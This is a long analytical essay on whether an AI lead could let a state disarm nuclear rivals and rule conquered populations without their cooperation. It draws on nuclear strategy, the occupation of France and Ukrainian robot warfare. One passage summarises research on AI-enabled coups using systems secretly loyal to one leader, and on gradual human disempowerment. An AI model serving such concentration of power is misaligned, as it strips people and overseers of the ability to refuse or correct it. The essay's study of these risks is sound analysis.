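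India also attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their war in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). Neither attack led to nuclear retaliation. The attacks suggest that a nuclear-armed state may tolerate some damage to its nuclear forces. But both victims could still retaliate, so we can't infer from either case what a government would do if it thought it was about to lose the ability to retaliate.

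### Cutting the order to fire

An attacker could instead try to block the order to fire. A state that wants to launch before its silos are hit has to detect the attack, inform its leaders, reach a decision and send out the order. It has about 30 minutes if the missiles come from another continent, and perhaps ten if they come from a submarine near its coast. If any of these steps is delayed, the silos could be destroyed before their missiles launch.

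AI would probably help an attacker most with cyberattacks. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to gain outright control of a warning system, but he points out that AI such as Anthropic's Mythos model can find software flaws, which an attacker might use to confuse or slow the defender. Winter-Levy also considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to affect command systems, and the hardest to assess.

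Nuclear command systems have many backups, and the American one consists of more than 150 separate systems. Some countries' bunkers are about 700 metres underground, and AI would be little help against them because the problem is reaching them rather than finding them. The weapons themselves use old technology and, as Goldstein and Salib note, are not connected to a network that anyone could hack. An attacker also can't safely test malware on the real system, since the defender might take the test for the start of a war. The attacker would have to practise on a copy, which would only be as accurate as its knowledge of the real system, whose details are closely guarded.

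A country's submarines may still retaliate if its government can no longer give orders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, the "letter of last resort", for the captain to open if Britain appears to have been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, for the same purpose. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to retaliate automatically, but Pimpale says that it gave officers in a bunker the authority to decide whether to launch.

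An attack on nuclear command is therefore more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that takes very powerful AI seriously, suggests that such an attack might give the attacker minutes or hours to hunt for the remaining weapons. Killing a country's leaders also removes the people who could order those weapons to stand down. If the attacker needs that order, it again depends on the rival's compliance.

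### Intercepting what survives

With missile defence, the first strike would not have to destroy every missile, because interceptors could stop the few it missed. The United States has 44 interceptors for defending the whole country against long-range missiles, and each has a 55 percent chance of hitting a warhead. If it fired four at each warhead, it would have about a 96 percent chance of stopping each one, but it would run out of interceptors after 11 warheads.

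Suppose one submarine survives and fires 200 warheads. For a 95 percent chance of stopping them all, the defence would have to fire 11 interceptors at each warhead, or 2,200 in total, assuming that each interceptor succeeds or fails independently. At the current price of about $70 million each, they would cost $154 billion. Pimpale expects AI and cheaper manufacturing to cut the price to about $3 million, which would bring the total down to $6.6 billion. This is what he means by reversing the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends. Missile defence has been at a disadvantage because interceptors cost more than the missiles they stop. If AI made interceptors cheaper than missiles, the attacker could outspend a rival that tried to overwhelm its defences.

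Decoys would raise the cost further. In space, a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead. If each warhead travelled with nine decoys that the defence couldn't tell apart from it, the defence would need 22,000 interceptors. AI might learn to recognise decoys, but it would need good data, and rivals can hide their decoy designs or stage misleading tests.

Interceptors in orbit could hit missiles on the way up, before they release their warheads and decoys. But satellites keep moving, so at any moment most of them are over the wrong part of the world. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably stopping a single North Korean missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors. Pimpale assumes 10,000 for one missile, and 100,000 for ten fired from the same place.

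In what he calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Pimpale estimates that 100,000 orbital interceptors would cost about $20 billion. This assumes that the cost of reaching orbit falls from $1,600 a kilogram to $100, and that each interceptor costs about $100,000, roughly a tenth of a 1980s estimate adjusted for inflation. At $1,600 a kilogram, the launches alone would cost $160 billion. The shield would be built to stop ten missiles, but Pimpale estimates that a submarine carries 10 to 20 and can fire about one a minute, so a full load could exhaust it. He would rely on ground-based interceptors to catch the rest. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American plan that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

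### Trusting an untested prediction

Even if all this equipment existed, a leader would have to decide whether to rely on it. No country can rehearse an attack on another's entire nuclear force, so the leader would have to estimate the chance of success from models. Lalwani imagines someone telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had found every weapon and that no attempt to deceive it had worked. Lalwani cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that states could also use AI to improve their deceptions.

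Suppose a completely successful strike would gain the attacker 50, and a failed one would cost it 1,000. If *s* is the chance of success, attacking is worthwhile only if 50*s* is greater than 1,000(1 − *s*), which requires *s* to be above 95.2 percent. An AI system reports a chance of 99.9 percent. The president thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the system's analysis is sound, and that if it isn't, the odds are even. The president's overall estimate is then

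0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.949,

which is just too low. The result would be the same if the system reported complete certainty, because the estimate would rise only to 0.95. To change the decision, the president would have to trust the system more.

Leaders may not be so careful. The Arms Control Association warns about automation bias, the tendency of people under stress to trust a machine over their own judgement. A leader who expected the rival to strike first would also need less confidence to attack, since holding back would no longer mean safety. And some governments may value their citizens' lives less. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a democratic United States would need to be almost certain of success, while an authoritarian government might accept greater losses for long-term security.

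### Whether the defender has time

Most of these defences work only if the rival can put them in place in time. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast the threatened states adapt. If the advantage arrives faster than they adapt, there will be periods when a disarming strike looks possible. Most of the estimates below are Pimpale's, and they are educated guesses.

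| Measure | Side | Time needed | Would the other side notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better AI analysis of existing intelligence | Attacker | Possibly very little | Perhaps not |
| Satellites and drones for finding submarines | Attacker | 2–4 years | Probably |
| Missile defence against a weakened retaliation | Attacker | 3–5 years | Yes |
| Mesh, cloth and decoys for mobile launchers | Defender | Weeks to months | Yes |
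| New submarines | Defender | 5–7 years, even with advanced AI | Yes |

The defender can protect its trucks faster than the attacker can build a missile shield, but it can't replace its submarines as quickly as the attacker can launch new satellites. The first row is the most worrying for the defender, because if AI suddenly made much better use of data a state was already collecting, its rivals might not know they had anything to respond to. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid progress in AI could change their conclusion, but they still expect testing, planning and political approval to take longer than the technical breakthrough.

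The rest of the attacker's programme takes years, while the American lead in AI, as far as public measurements can show, is about three or four months. If China could build the same systems a few months later, it would also have had years to see the American ones coming. It has already increased its arsenal from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, according to Pentagon estimates that Pimpale cites. In the earlier example, doubling the launchers from 200 to 400 would cut the attacker's chance of total success from 13 percent to 2 percent. Pimpale answers that an attacker with much better AI could add weapons more cheaply than the defender, so an arms race would eventually favour the attacker, but this requires its AI lead to last.

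How well a country could respond therefore depends on whether it has its own AI. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China even after winning the race to AGI, that Russia would be more vulnerable because it has almost no AI industry, and that countries with small arsenals would be the most vulnerable. The ranking is convincing, though Russia may be less vulnerable than it appears. Pimpale expected Russia to depend on freely available models several years behind the best, but Raschka's comparison in December 2026 found that such models were only about three months behind. Russia would still lack the chips to run them at scale.

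### The dangers of making retaliation certain

A government that feared a disarming strike could also change who can fire its weapons. In the United States, as far as the public knows, only the president can order a nuclear launch. Goldstein and Salib suggest that if AI-guided drones made assassination easy, the country might give that power to more people. Other states might build systems that fire automatically unless somebody sends a coded message at regular intervals to stop them. A weaker state could threaten to damage the world's climate by setting off a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which no missile defence could prevent.

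Giving more people the authority to launch makes a disarming attack harder, because the attacker has to stop all of them. But it also requires the defender to trust each of them not to launch by mistake or without orders. If each of 100 commanders has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 1 percent a year, or nearly 10 percent over a decade.

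Automating a nuclear launch removes the risk of a rogue officer, but also the person who might recognise a false alarm. In 1980, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute from telling him that hundreds of missiles were on their way when he learned in a second call that the warning was a mistake. In 1983, sunlight reflecting off clouds caused Soviet satellites to falsely signal a missile launch. According to a retired Soviet general whom Pimpale cites, planners briefly considered making retaliation fully automatic but decided that the danger of accidental war was too great.

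International consensus is growing that people should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Arms Control Association points out that governments have no agreed definition of human control and no way to enforce it. It also warns that AI will leave leaders less time to think. Winter-Levy notes that even simpler precautions, such as driving missile trucks faster, carry risks because the trucks are more likely to crash.

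## Whether a victor could do without the loser's cooperation

If a disarming strike succeeds, the loser can no longer retaliate, but the victor still has to get what it fought for, unless it wanted only to remove the loser's weapons. The third premise of the argument about AI is that the victor could take and hold what it wanted without the cooperation of the loser's people. Brute force can achieve only what requires no collaboration, so the premise may be true for some aims but not others.

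### How much different aims require

Destroying the loser's weapons requires the least cooperation, since a bomb can wreck missiles without any help from their crews. Preventing the loser from building new weapons is harder because its engineers still know how, so the victor has to watch them indefinitely or give them a reason not to try.

How much cooperation a victor needs to hold land depends mainly on who lives there. A garrison can keep an uninhabited island by itself. In a city, it needs most residents not to attack it and somebody to keep the water and electricity running. An oil field in a desert is more like the island, because the victor can bring its own drillers and fence off the site, but a pipeline through inhabited country is easy to sabotage.

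Soldiers can empty a treasury once without the loser's help. Taxes are a share of what people go on producing, so collecting them requires people to keep working and officials to keep track of what they earn. Running an advanced chip factory requires even more cooperation, from its engineers and from the foreign companies that supply it. Loyalty consists entirely of other people's choices, and so does recognition, meaning other governments' acceptance of the victor's claim as lawful.

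The last column of this table assumes machines that can do nearly any job a person can, including physical work.

| Aim | What the victor needs today | What it would need with capable AI and robots |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying an arsenal | Nothing from the loser, except to prevent rebuilding | Nothing, if machines can watch for rebuilding |
| Holding empty land | Nothing from the loser | Nothing |
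| Holding a populated country | Residents who mostly don't resist, and officials who keep services going | Possibly nothing, if machines can police the country and run its services |
| Extracting minerals | Little, if the victor brings workers and can guard the routes | Nothing |
| Running an advanced chip factory | Skilled staff and foreign suppliers | Foreign suppliers, until the victor can make the parts itself |
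| Collecting taxes | People who work, and officials who assess them | The same, though the victor could take the output of machines instead |
| Recognition | Governments that agree to give it | The same |
| Loyalty | People who come to feel it | The same |

### How France paid for its own occupation

The best-documented case of a victor exploiting a modern economy is the German occupation of France from 1940 to 1944. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) describes how Germany charged France 400 million francs a day for the occupation, far more than it cost. The Banque de France credited the money to a German account, and the Germans spent it on French goods. A French finance inspector later wrote that the Germans had always paid properly, but "with the money that they stole from us". Germany had also fixed an exchange rate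 that overvalued the mark by at least 50 percent, which made French goods cheap for German buyers.

France's payments to Germany came to 37 percent of French GDP in 1941 and 55 percent in 1943. In constant prices, the payments totalled 111 percent of France's GDP in 1939, the last year before the defeat. Germany also looted goods, mostly in 1940, and White, in *The Long Shadow of Vichy*, puts the total with loot at 147 percent. By these figures, direct seizure accounts for about a quarter of what Germany took, and French institutions handled the rest. The collaborating government at Vichy covered 30 percent of the payments with taxes and 36 percent by selling bonds, and created new money for the remainder. French banks bought the bonds, and French factories filled the German orders.

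Germany needed very few people to supervise all this. The *New Yorker* review *From the Ashes* (2005) cites the historian Tony Judt's count of 1,500 Nazi administrators and 6,000 German police for a country of some 40 million, or one German for about 5,300 French people. The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor* gives a higher figure of just under 40,000 occupation officers until 1943, presumably because it counts more kinds of staff, but even that is only one per thousand inhabitants. A rule of thumb from the RAND analyst James Quinlivan suggests that controlling a restive population takes about 20 soldiers or police per thousand, which would have meant 800,000 for France. Germany also kept large combat forces in France to meet an Allied landing. These must have discouraged revolt, so the number of administrators and police understates what control required.

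According to EHRI's *General Introduction Part II*, a teaching resource on the Holocaust, Germany had neither the staff nor the money to govern Western Europe directly, so it chose to supervise the existing local authorities and leave daily business to them. Judt (1992) concluded that the Nazis could not have dominated most of the continent for so long unless its people had either collaborated or resigned themselves to German rule.

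The French cooperated partly because their leaders expected Germany to win the war and wanted a good place in the Europe that followed. They also feared that direct German rule would be worse. Germany also still held nearly a million French prisoners of war in 1941, and in 1942 it agreed to release 50,000 of them in return for 150,000 French workers. The French premier, Pierre Laval, announced the scheme on the radio and hinted at dreadful consequences if workers did not come forward.

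This was coercion after a victory, as in Xenophon's story of the villagers in the hills. The conquest had made the threat so obvious that the Germans rarely had to repeat it. Schelling makes the same point in *The Diplomacy of Violence* about the American occupation of Mexico City. The Americans didn't need to explain what they might do to the city, because the Mexican government had recently seen them shell Vera Cruz and refuse to let women and children leave.

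The threats also had limits. In February 1943 Vichy made labour service compulsory for young men, and many joined the Resistance instead. Moving workers to Germany also took them from French factories supplying the German army. Albert Speer, the German munitions minister, eventually exempted workers in some of those factories from the labour draft his government had ordered.

### Whether conquest pays

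In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) generalised from cases like this one: the German occupations in both world wars, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr, the Japanese empire and the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe. He concluded that ruthless invaders can profit from a conquered industrial society by repressing opposition and forcing people to collaborate. He estimated that, overall, a resentful conquered country contributes about half as much economically as a committed ally of the same size.

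He disputed the common view that nationalism turns every modern occupation into a quagmire. He thinks development makes a country easier to exploit, partly because people who don't farm can't feed themselves, so a conqueror can make them choose between working and starving. Western Europeans contributed far more to the German war economy than Poles, Ukrainians or Russians did, although the Germans treated Eastern Europeans much more brutally.

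Liberman doesn't count what a conqueror loses in winning the war or when other states respond. In his review of the book, *Vassals can be good for you* (1996), Alex Danchev objects that these losses are the reason conquest usually fails. Germany's invasion of Belgium in 1914 brought Britain into the war, and Japan's expansion led to war with the United States. This is a fair objection to the book's title, but it doesn't help much here, because a state that had already disarmed its rivals would have far less to fear from other states. Liberman's narrower question is therefore the one that matters for the third premise.

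*The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (Brooks 1999) raises two objections that do apply. The first is that Liberman could study only countries that someone had conquered, and countries that are easy to conquer may also be easy to exploit. France gave up in six weeks, while Britain fought on and would probably have resisted an occupation too. The second is that Liberman's only case since 1945 is his weakest. A RAND study estimated that the Soviet empire cost as much as 3 percent of Soviet national product in 1980, with almost two thirds of that spent in Eastern Europe. In 1988, the Soviet premier was shocked to learn that subsidies to the region came to an estimated $17 billion a year.

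Brooks accepts that popular resistance often fails, but mainly argues that advanced economies now offer a conqueror less even when nobody resists. An invader could ship an industrial economy's machines home, but much of the wealth in a knowledge economy is in people's skills, and machines may be of little use without the workers who know them. The most skilled people are also the most able to leave. New products need investors willing to take risks, and few will invest where a conqueror can confiscate the profits. Companies also encourage new ideas by supervising their staff less closely, while an occupier has to supervise them more.

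A conqueror of one country might also capture only part of a production process, because companies now spread production over several countries. The chip industry is an extreme case. Mark Liu, then chairman of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, told CNN in 2022 that an invader could not operate the company's factories because they depend on constant contact with firms in Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts, software and diagnosis. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, could remotely disable the ones in Taiwan.

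Brooks calls his arguments deductive and says none is decisive alone. The arguments remain untested because nobody has conquered a knowledge economy since he wrote. But they fit the estimate that a few thousand Germans could supervise France in 1941 only because French people knew how to run the country.

Capable AI would undermine most of these arguments. If machines could do skilled work, the conqueror could bring its own machines, which would not emigrate or need persuading to work. It could do its research at home and wouldn't have to attract investors to the occupied country. Surveillance would also become cheaper, because AI could read what data banks collect. Liberman had already argued that cameras, microphones and data banks help the police more than computers and photocopiers help rebels, even though in 1996 people still had to do the reading.

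AI might also make a foreign chip factory less worth seizing, since a state whose machines could run the factory could probably build one at home. It still could not create more land, ore or river water, so if skills stop being scarce, the most valuable things in another country may again be those that a conqueror can hold by guarding them.

### Power that depends on obedience

In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), the American political theorist Gene Sharp argued that a ruler has no power except what other people supply. They provide the skills, run the railways, and carry out the punishments that frighten everyone else. If enough of them refuse, the ruler loses that power. Sharp later proposed that countries could defend themselves by preparing their people to withhold cooperation from an occupier, making the occupation useless.

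The occupation of the Ruhr, a case in Liberman's study, comes close to testing whether a victor can do without the loser's cooperation. French and Belgian troops occupied the region, Germany's main source of coal, in January 1923 after Germany fell behind on its reparations. The German government called for passive resistance, and miners and railwaymen stopped work. According to Brooks, Liberman concedes that the first phase of the occupation did not pay, but blames the occupiers' lack of ruthlessness. The French then brought in their own railwaymen to run the trains. Germany was paying the strikers with newly printed money while its currency collapsed, and it called off the resistance in September.

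The occupation of the Ruhr supports both sides of the argument. The refusal to cooperate deprived the occupiers of coal, as Sharp would expect, but it hurt the people who refused more than it hurt the French. A victor with enough replacement workers could have waited for the refusal to end. French railwaymen replaced some of the workers who refused, as robots might do on a larger scale.

Sharp's theory does not distinguish the cooperation of the conquered from that of the conqueror's own soldiers and officials. A ruler who wants only to expel or kill a population needs nothing from the victims, but does need people willing to carry out the orders. The philosopher Hannah Arendt recognized this difference. Bernstein, in *Violence*, quotes her view that Gandhi's nonviolent resistance would have ended in "massacre and submission" if he had faced Hitler or Stalin instead of the British. In *On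 Violence*, quoted in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), she wrote that no government had ever relied exclusively on violence, and that even a ruler who governs by torture needs the secret police and its informers.

Arendt allowed one exception, robot soldiers, which would remove the human factor completely and might let one man with a push button destroy anyone he pleased. In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), she repeated a prediction that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". The prediction was badly wrong, but her reasoning doesn't depend on when robots replace soldiers.

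Schelling used Denmark as an example of people submitting to a threat, and for most of the German occupation the Danes did submit. But Arendt cited it as a case where nonviolent protest worked. In the autumn of 1943, the German diplomat Georg Duckwitz leaked a plan to deport the Danish Jews, and Danes helped more than 7,000 people escape by boat to Sweden. Arendt thought that open resistance had weakened the resolve of the German officials in Denmark. The rescue therefore depended partly on Germans who would not do as they were told, and a force of obedient machines would have had no one to leak the plan.

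### Replacing the people who might refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply similar reasoning to coups in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that anyone seizing power has always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI could take over their work. The danger is greatest if the systems are built to be loyal to one leader, openly or secretly, or if a small group controls the best systems. They write about domestic takeovers, but an occupier could use AI in the same way. Vichy's tax officials and policemen could have slowed down or resigned, but software doing their jobs would continue as long as the occupier controlled it.

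*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a slower process that requires no conqueror. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does that work better, the need weakens, and people may lose influence without anyone deciding to take it from them. A conquered population could lose its influence much faster, since an occupier starts with no loyalty to it.

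A small calculation shows how automation reduces the power to refuse. Let *Y* be what the occupied economy could produce, *a* the share that the victor's machines can produce without local people, and *b* the share of the remaining output that local people supply under threat. The victor gets

*V* = *aY* + (1 − *a*)*bY*.

Suppose *Y* is 100 and *b* is 0.5. With no automation, the victor gets 50, and a general strike would reduce this to nothing. If machines can produce 80 percent of the output, the victor gets all 80 of that plus half of the remaining 20, for a total of 90. It would then lose only 10 in a strike instead of 50, so the population's leverage has fallen by four fifths.

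The parts of an economy often depend on one another, but the formula assumes they are separable. Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps in sequence, and if machines could do all but one, the people who did the remaining step could still stop the factory. This leverage may therefore last until automation is nearly complete and then disappear quickly. Ports, power grids and hospitals probably fall somewhere between a single sequence of steps and a set of separate parts.

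If the victor no longer needs the population's work, it has less reason to keep people safe. Genghis Khan spared captives only after he discovered a use for them. Nazi Germany wanted production from France and so left a French government in place, while in much of Eastern Europe it planned to remove the people and keep the land. So the third premise, if true, would remove one of the protections that defeated people have usually had, though others would remain, such as the victor's own laws and morals.

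### Robots on the battlefield

The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence of what machines can already take by force. In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. In July 2025, the Third Assault Brigade reported taking a position with robots and drones after other units had failed to storm it. A robot carrying explosives blew open a bunker. When a second robot approached, the surviving Russians put out a sign saying they wanted to surrender, and drones guided them to the Ukrainian lines. In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that uncrewed systems had captured another position without infantry, and that the Russians there had also surrendered.

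These accounts come from the Ukrainian side, which has an interest in making its robots look good. If they are accurate, they support the premise in one respect, since the attackers took defended ground without risking any soldiers on it. But the defenders in the last two cases did cooperate in Schelling's sense, because they walked into captivity themselves, like the man in the come-along hold. From the Russian command's point of view, the robots took the positions by force, but they did so by coercing the men inside. If the men had refused, the robots could probably have killed them and left the positions empty, so complying did more to save the men's lives than to help the Ukrainians.

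Holding ground is usually harder for a machine than destroying what stands on it. The Third Assault Brigade did report that a robot with a heavy machine gun held a front-line position for 45 days, going back for ammunition and maintenance about every two days. But a trench is simple to hold because everyone who approaches from one direction is an enemy. A robot policing a town would have to tell a smuggler from a shopkeeper, search a flat, and decide how to respond to a crowd of teenagers throwing stones.

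Soldiers still steer most of these machines by radio, and technicians repair them close to the front. Most of Ukraine's ground robots carry supplies or evacuate the wounded. Whether machines could occupy a country depends heavily on how many of them one person can supervise. Under Quinlivan's rule, a restive country of 40 million would need 800,000 police or soldiers. If each robot replaced one of them but needed its own operator, the occupier would save lives but not labour. If one person could supervise 100 robots, the occupier would need 8,000 people, about as many as Judt counted in France, and could do without the French police.

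Civilian work is further from full automation than these battlefield examples suggest. According to the International Federation of Robotics, South Korea had the most heavily automated factories in the world in 2023, with 1,012 robots for every 10,000 workers, or about one for every ten. Factories are also the easiest places to use robots. Elsewhere, people still have to do jobs such as crawling under a floor to fix a leaking pipe. AI that is superhuman at research might quickly design robots without these limits, but factories would still have to build millions of them before robots could run a foreign country.

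### What machines could not supply

Even with full automation, a victor would still need the loser's cooperation for some things, such as getting information that exists only in somebody's head. An AI could probably work out how a factory's process runs by studying the equipment, but it can't deduce a long random password or where an engineer buried a hard drive. The victor could search for this information or do without it, but to get it quickly it would have to persuade or threaten someone who has it.

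The victor also still depends on whoever controls its machines. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Weakening of Power Through Violence* interprets Arendt's exception to mean that rulers could do without support only if their robots obeyed perfectly. Robots would not meet that standard if enemies could hack them, if their makers had trained them to refuse some orders, or if they needed a large staff of engineers to keep them running, since the engineers could go on strike. Automation might replace thousands of people who could object with a few dozen and leave those few with great power.

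Force can't produce loyalty either, though for a different reason. A victor can make people attend a parade, and surveillance might detect everyone who cheers without meaning it, but neither makes people loyal. Manipulation might change what people feel, but it would then have succeeded by winning their cooperation. A victor can do without loyalty if it wants only quiet, but not if it wants to unite two nations or convert people to its religion or political system.

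Victors can coerce recognition and have often dictated peace treaties, though modern law treats a treaty as void if a state obtained it by an unlawful threat or use of force. A victor also usually wants recognition from states it has not beaten. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, and after driving out the Germans it held them with troops and police until 1991. The United States never recognised the annexation, and representatives of the three former governments continued to work there throughout.

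## Gains a nuclear-armed rival would not go to nuclear war over

A state with superintelligence might gain a great deal without disarming its nuclear-armed rivals, a position Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance. This weaker version of the argument does not require the state to find submarines or intercept warheads, but it depends on how much its rivals would accept without going to nuclear war.

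### Threats at home and abroad

In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling uses the national border as a rough dividing line. A threat to fight for the homeland is credible even if unstated, but a state has to work to convince others that it would fight for anything abroad. When Churchill promised to fight on the beaches, nobody thought he had first considered whether this was the best policy. Britain's declaration of war over Poland, by contrast, was a policy decision, and the government could have decided otherwise.

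In a crisis, a state will stand firm as long as the risk of nuclear war is no more than *V*/(*V* + *N*), where *V* is what it would lose by giving way and *N* is what it would lose in the war. If conquest would be as bad as nuclear war, *V* equals *N* and the state will accept a risk of up to 50 percent. If *N* is 1,000 and the stake is a distant reef worth 1, it will accept a risk of only about 0.1 percent.

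A state can make a distant threat more credible by putting its own people in the way. Schelling discusses the small American garrison in West Berlin, which could not have stopped the Soviet army. But an attack could have killed American soldiers, and the United States could hardly have failed to respond. Strategists call such a force a tripwire.

Schelling called his dividing line very tentative, and some attacks on a nuclear power's own soil have not led to nuclear war. In August 2024, Ukraine occupied hundreds of square kilometres of Russia's Kursk region, and Russia fought back with conventional forces that were capable of recovering the land. But a state facing a far superior AI-equipped army might have to choose between accepting the loss and using nuclear weapons. It might give up more than Russia would, or it might use nuclear weapons sooner, as NATO planned to do in the Cold War if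 Soviet tanks overran its defences.

### How often states take and how often they extort

In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), the political scientist Dan Altman compared two ways states gained territory from each other between 1918 and 2016. He found 112 land grabs, in which a state seized part of another's territory and hoped to avoid a war, and only 13 cessions in which a state handed territory over because of a publicly declared threat. Richard Maass draws on Altman's work in *Salami Tactics* (2021) to put the ratio of territorial gains by fait accompli to gains by threat at about nine to one.

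Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, explains the difference with an armed criminal who meets a rich man holding his wallet. The criminal can shoot the man and take the wallet, or threaten to shoot him unless he hands it over. He can also grab it and bet that the man won't attack him to get it back. Altman treats the grab as a third method because it leaves the victim able to fight.

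Snatching a wallet is taking by force, but keeping it is a second step that relies on deterrence. Altman similarly notes that a state needs no credibility to make a gain, but that credibility helps it keep control afterwards. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 went almost perfectly at both steps. According to *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* (Colas 2022), Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and most of its navy, and suffered one casualty.

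Altman's totals are good evidence that taking by force is a normal way to gain land, even for states without overwhelming superiority, but weaker evidence that threats don't work. His count of cessions leaves out private threats and cases where a government gave way before anyone threatened it. He also weights every episode equally, so Czechoslovakia's surrender of the Sudetenland in 1938 counts the same as the seizure of a reef.

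### Whether seizures lead to war

Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) reports that before 1945 states often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories, whereas now they more often seize a small region and then try to avoid a war. They increasingly pick places with few inhabitants and no garrison. In his doctoral thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), Altman found that two thirds of land grabs since 1918 were in grey areas, such as islands between two countries or stretches of unclear border, where a gain is less likely to provoke war.

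Islands have been the safest targets. By 2018, Altman had counted 36 seizures of islands since 1918, and only Argentina's seizure of the Falklands in 1982 had led to war. No third country had fired a shot to defend any of the victims. Britain's nuclear weapons didn't deter Argentina, and Britain recovered the islands with conventional forces.

The gamble fails more often on land. Altman's book *Taking Territory* covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. It shows that miscalculated faits accomplis started many of the wars since 1945, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). Colas adds that a vigorous military response is often enough to defeat a seizure. Altman's 2018 list of fighting between nuclear powers has only two entries, both over small pieces of land. China and the Soviet Union fought over a river island in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought over mountain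 positions at Kargil in 1999.

A state can often seize something small without starting a war, even from a nuclear power, but most of these gains are very small. The Economist, using Altman's data, reports that once small islands and empty land are excluded, violent attempts to take territory have dropped from about one a year to nearly zero. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the value of the land usually can't explain why states seize it, and that states more often want to be seen seizing it. A state could repeat these successes for a century and still gain little. An AI leader would need bigger gains, or small ones that added up, to benefit a great deal.

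### Proxy and regional wars

A state could gain more from wars in other countries. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States. They argue that nuclear powers generally keep nuclear weapons out of proxy wars, so the side with stronger conventional forces can usually expect to win. A state with a large lead in AI could therefore start such wars almost whenever it wanted. Wars might become much more common without much more risk of a nuclear one, provided that the leading state didn't invade a country whose nuclear arsenal was still intact.

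Strategists have long called this pattern the stability–instability paradox. The less anyone expects a nuclear war, the safer it is to fight a small war.

Both parts of Goldstein and Salib's claim need qualifying. Russia has repeatedly hinted at nuclear use over Ukraine, so the convention against nuclear threats in proxy wars is weaker than they suggest. The side with stronger conventional forces has also lost several such wars, including the American war in Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. But those wars became unpopular partly because soldiers kept dying. A state that sent machines would lose fewer of its own people, so its will to fight would be harder to wear down. The state would still have to govern any territory it captured or find local allies who could.

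This route uses brute force against the country under attack if the leader's side simply overruns it. It also relies on deterrence, because the leader needs the nuclear power that supports that country to stay out. Staying out is perhaps the easiest kind of compliance to get, because it requires no humiliating announcement and a government can always say that it never meant to intervene.

### Gains too small to fight over

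The second route is to take a lot in small pieces. This is usually called salami tactics, after the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi's claim to have cut off parts of a rival party like slices of salami. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling credits the invention to children and describes a child who, told not to go in the water, sits on the bank with his feet in it. He then stands up and starts wading, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

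Suppose that a territory is worth 50 to the state that holds it, that a nuclear war would do that state 950 worth of damage, and that any serious resistance carries a 1 percent risk of such a war. By the rule above, the state would accept up to a 5 percent risk to keep the whole territory, so it would resist a rival that tried to take it all at once. But if the rival takes it in ten slices worth 5 each, the state will accept only about a 0.5 percent risk for each slice. It therefore lets the first slice go, and if it thinks about the others in the same way, it loses the whole territory.

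A state that looks ahead will also count the slices it might lose later. It will resist over the first slice if more than about 9.6 is at stake, since 9.6/(9.6 + 950) is 1 percent. Let *f* be its estimate of the chance that accepting the first loss will lead to the loss of the other nine slices, and assume that resisting now would prevent this. The amount at stake is then 5 + 45*f*, which passes 9.6 when *f* is a little over 0.1. The tactic therefore works only while the victim thinks there is less than about a 10 percent chance that the attacker will go on to take the other nine slices.

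Maass reaches a similar result with a formal model. He finds that salami tactics are most attractive when the victim would lose a lot by retaliating, is unlikely to be able to reverse the gain, and doesn't much fear further losses, and when the attacker can seize the gain with little effort and expects more opportunities. An AI lead would probably help with four of these five conditions. A leader with superior forces could make retaliation more damaging to the victim and its own gains harder to reverse, seize things with less effort, and expect more chances later. But it would struggle to calm its rival's fears, because a rival that sees the gap widen every month has good reason to expect further losses.

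Maass suggests that an attacker can ease these fears by claiming a limited and legitimate aim, or by blaming private citizens. One of his cases is the American acquisition of Florida from Spain in the 1810s, which began with local seizures and ended with a treaty in which Spain conceded the rest.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a similar campaign by a country that leads in AI, but much of it consists of demands. The United States might build up overwhelming conventional forces near Taiwan and use propaganda to convince the Chinese elite that a war over the island would end in defeat. This is coercion by denial, supported by persuasion. The essay also describes deniable attacks on a rival's industry and military research. These would be brute force, because they would work without the rival doing anything or even knowing who was responsible.

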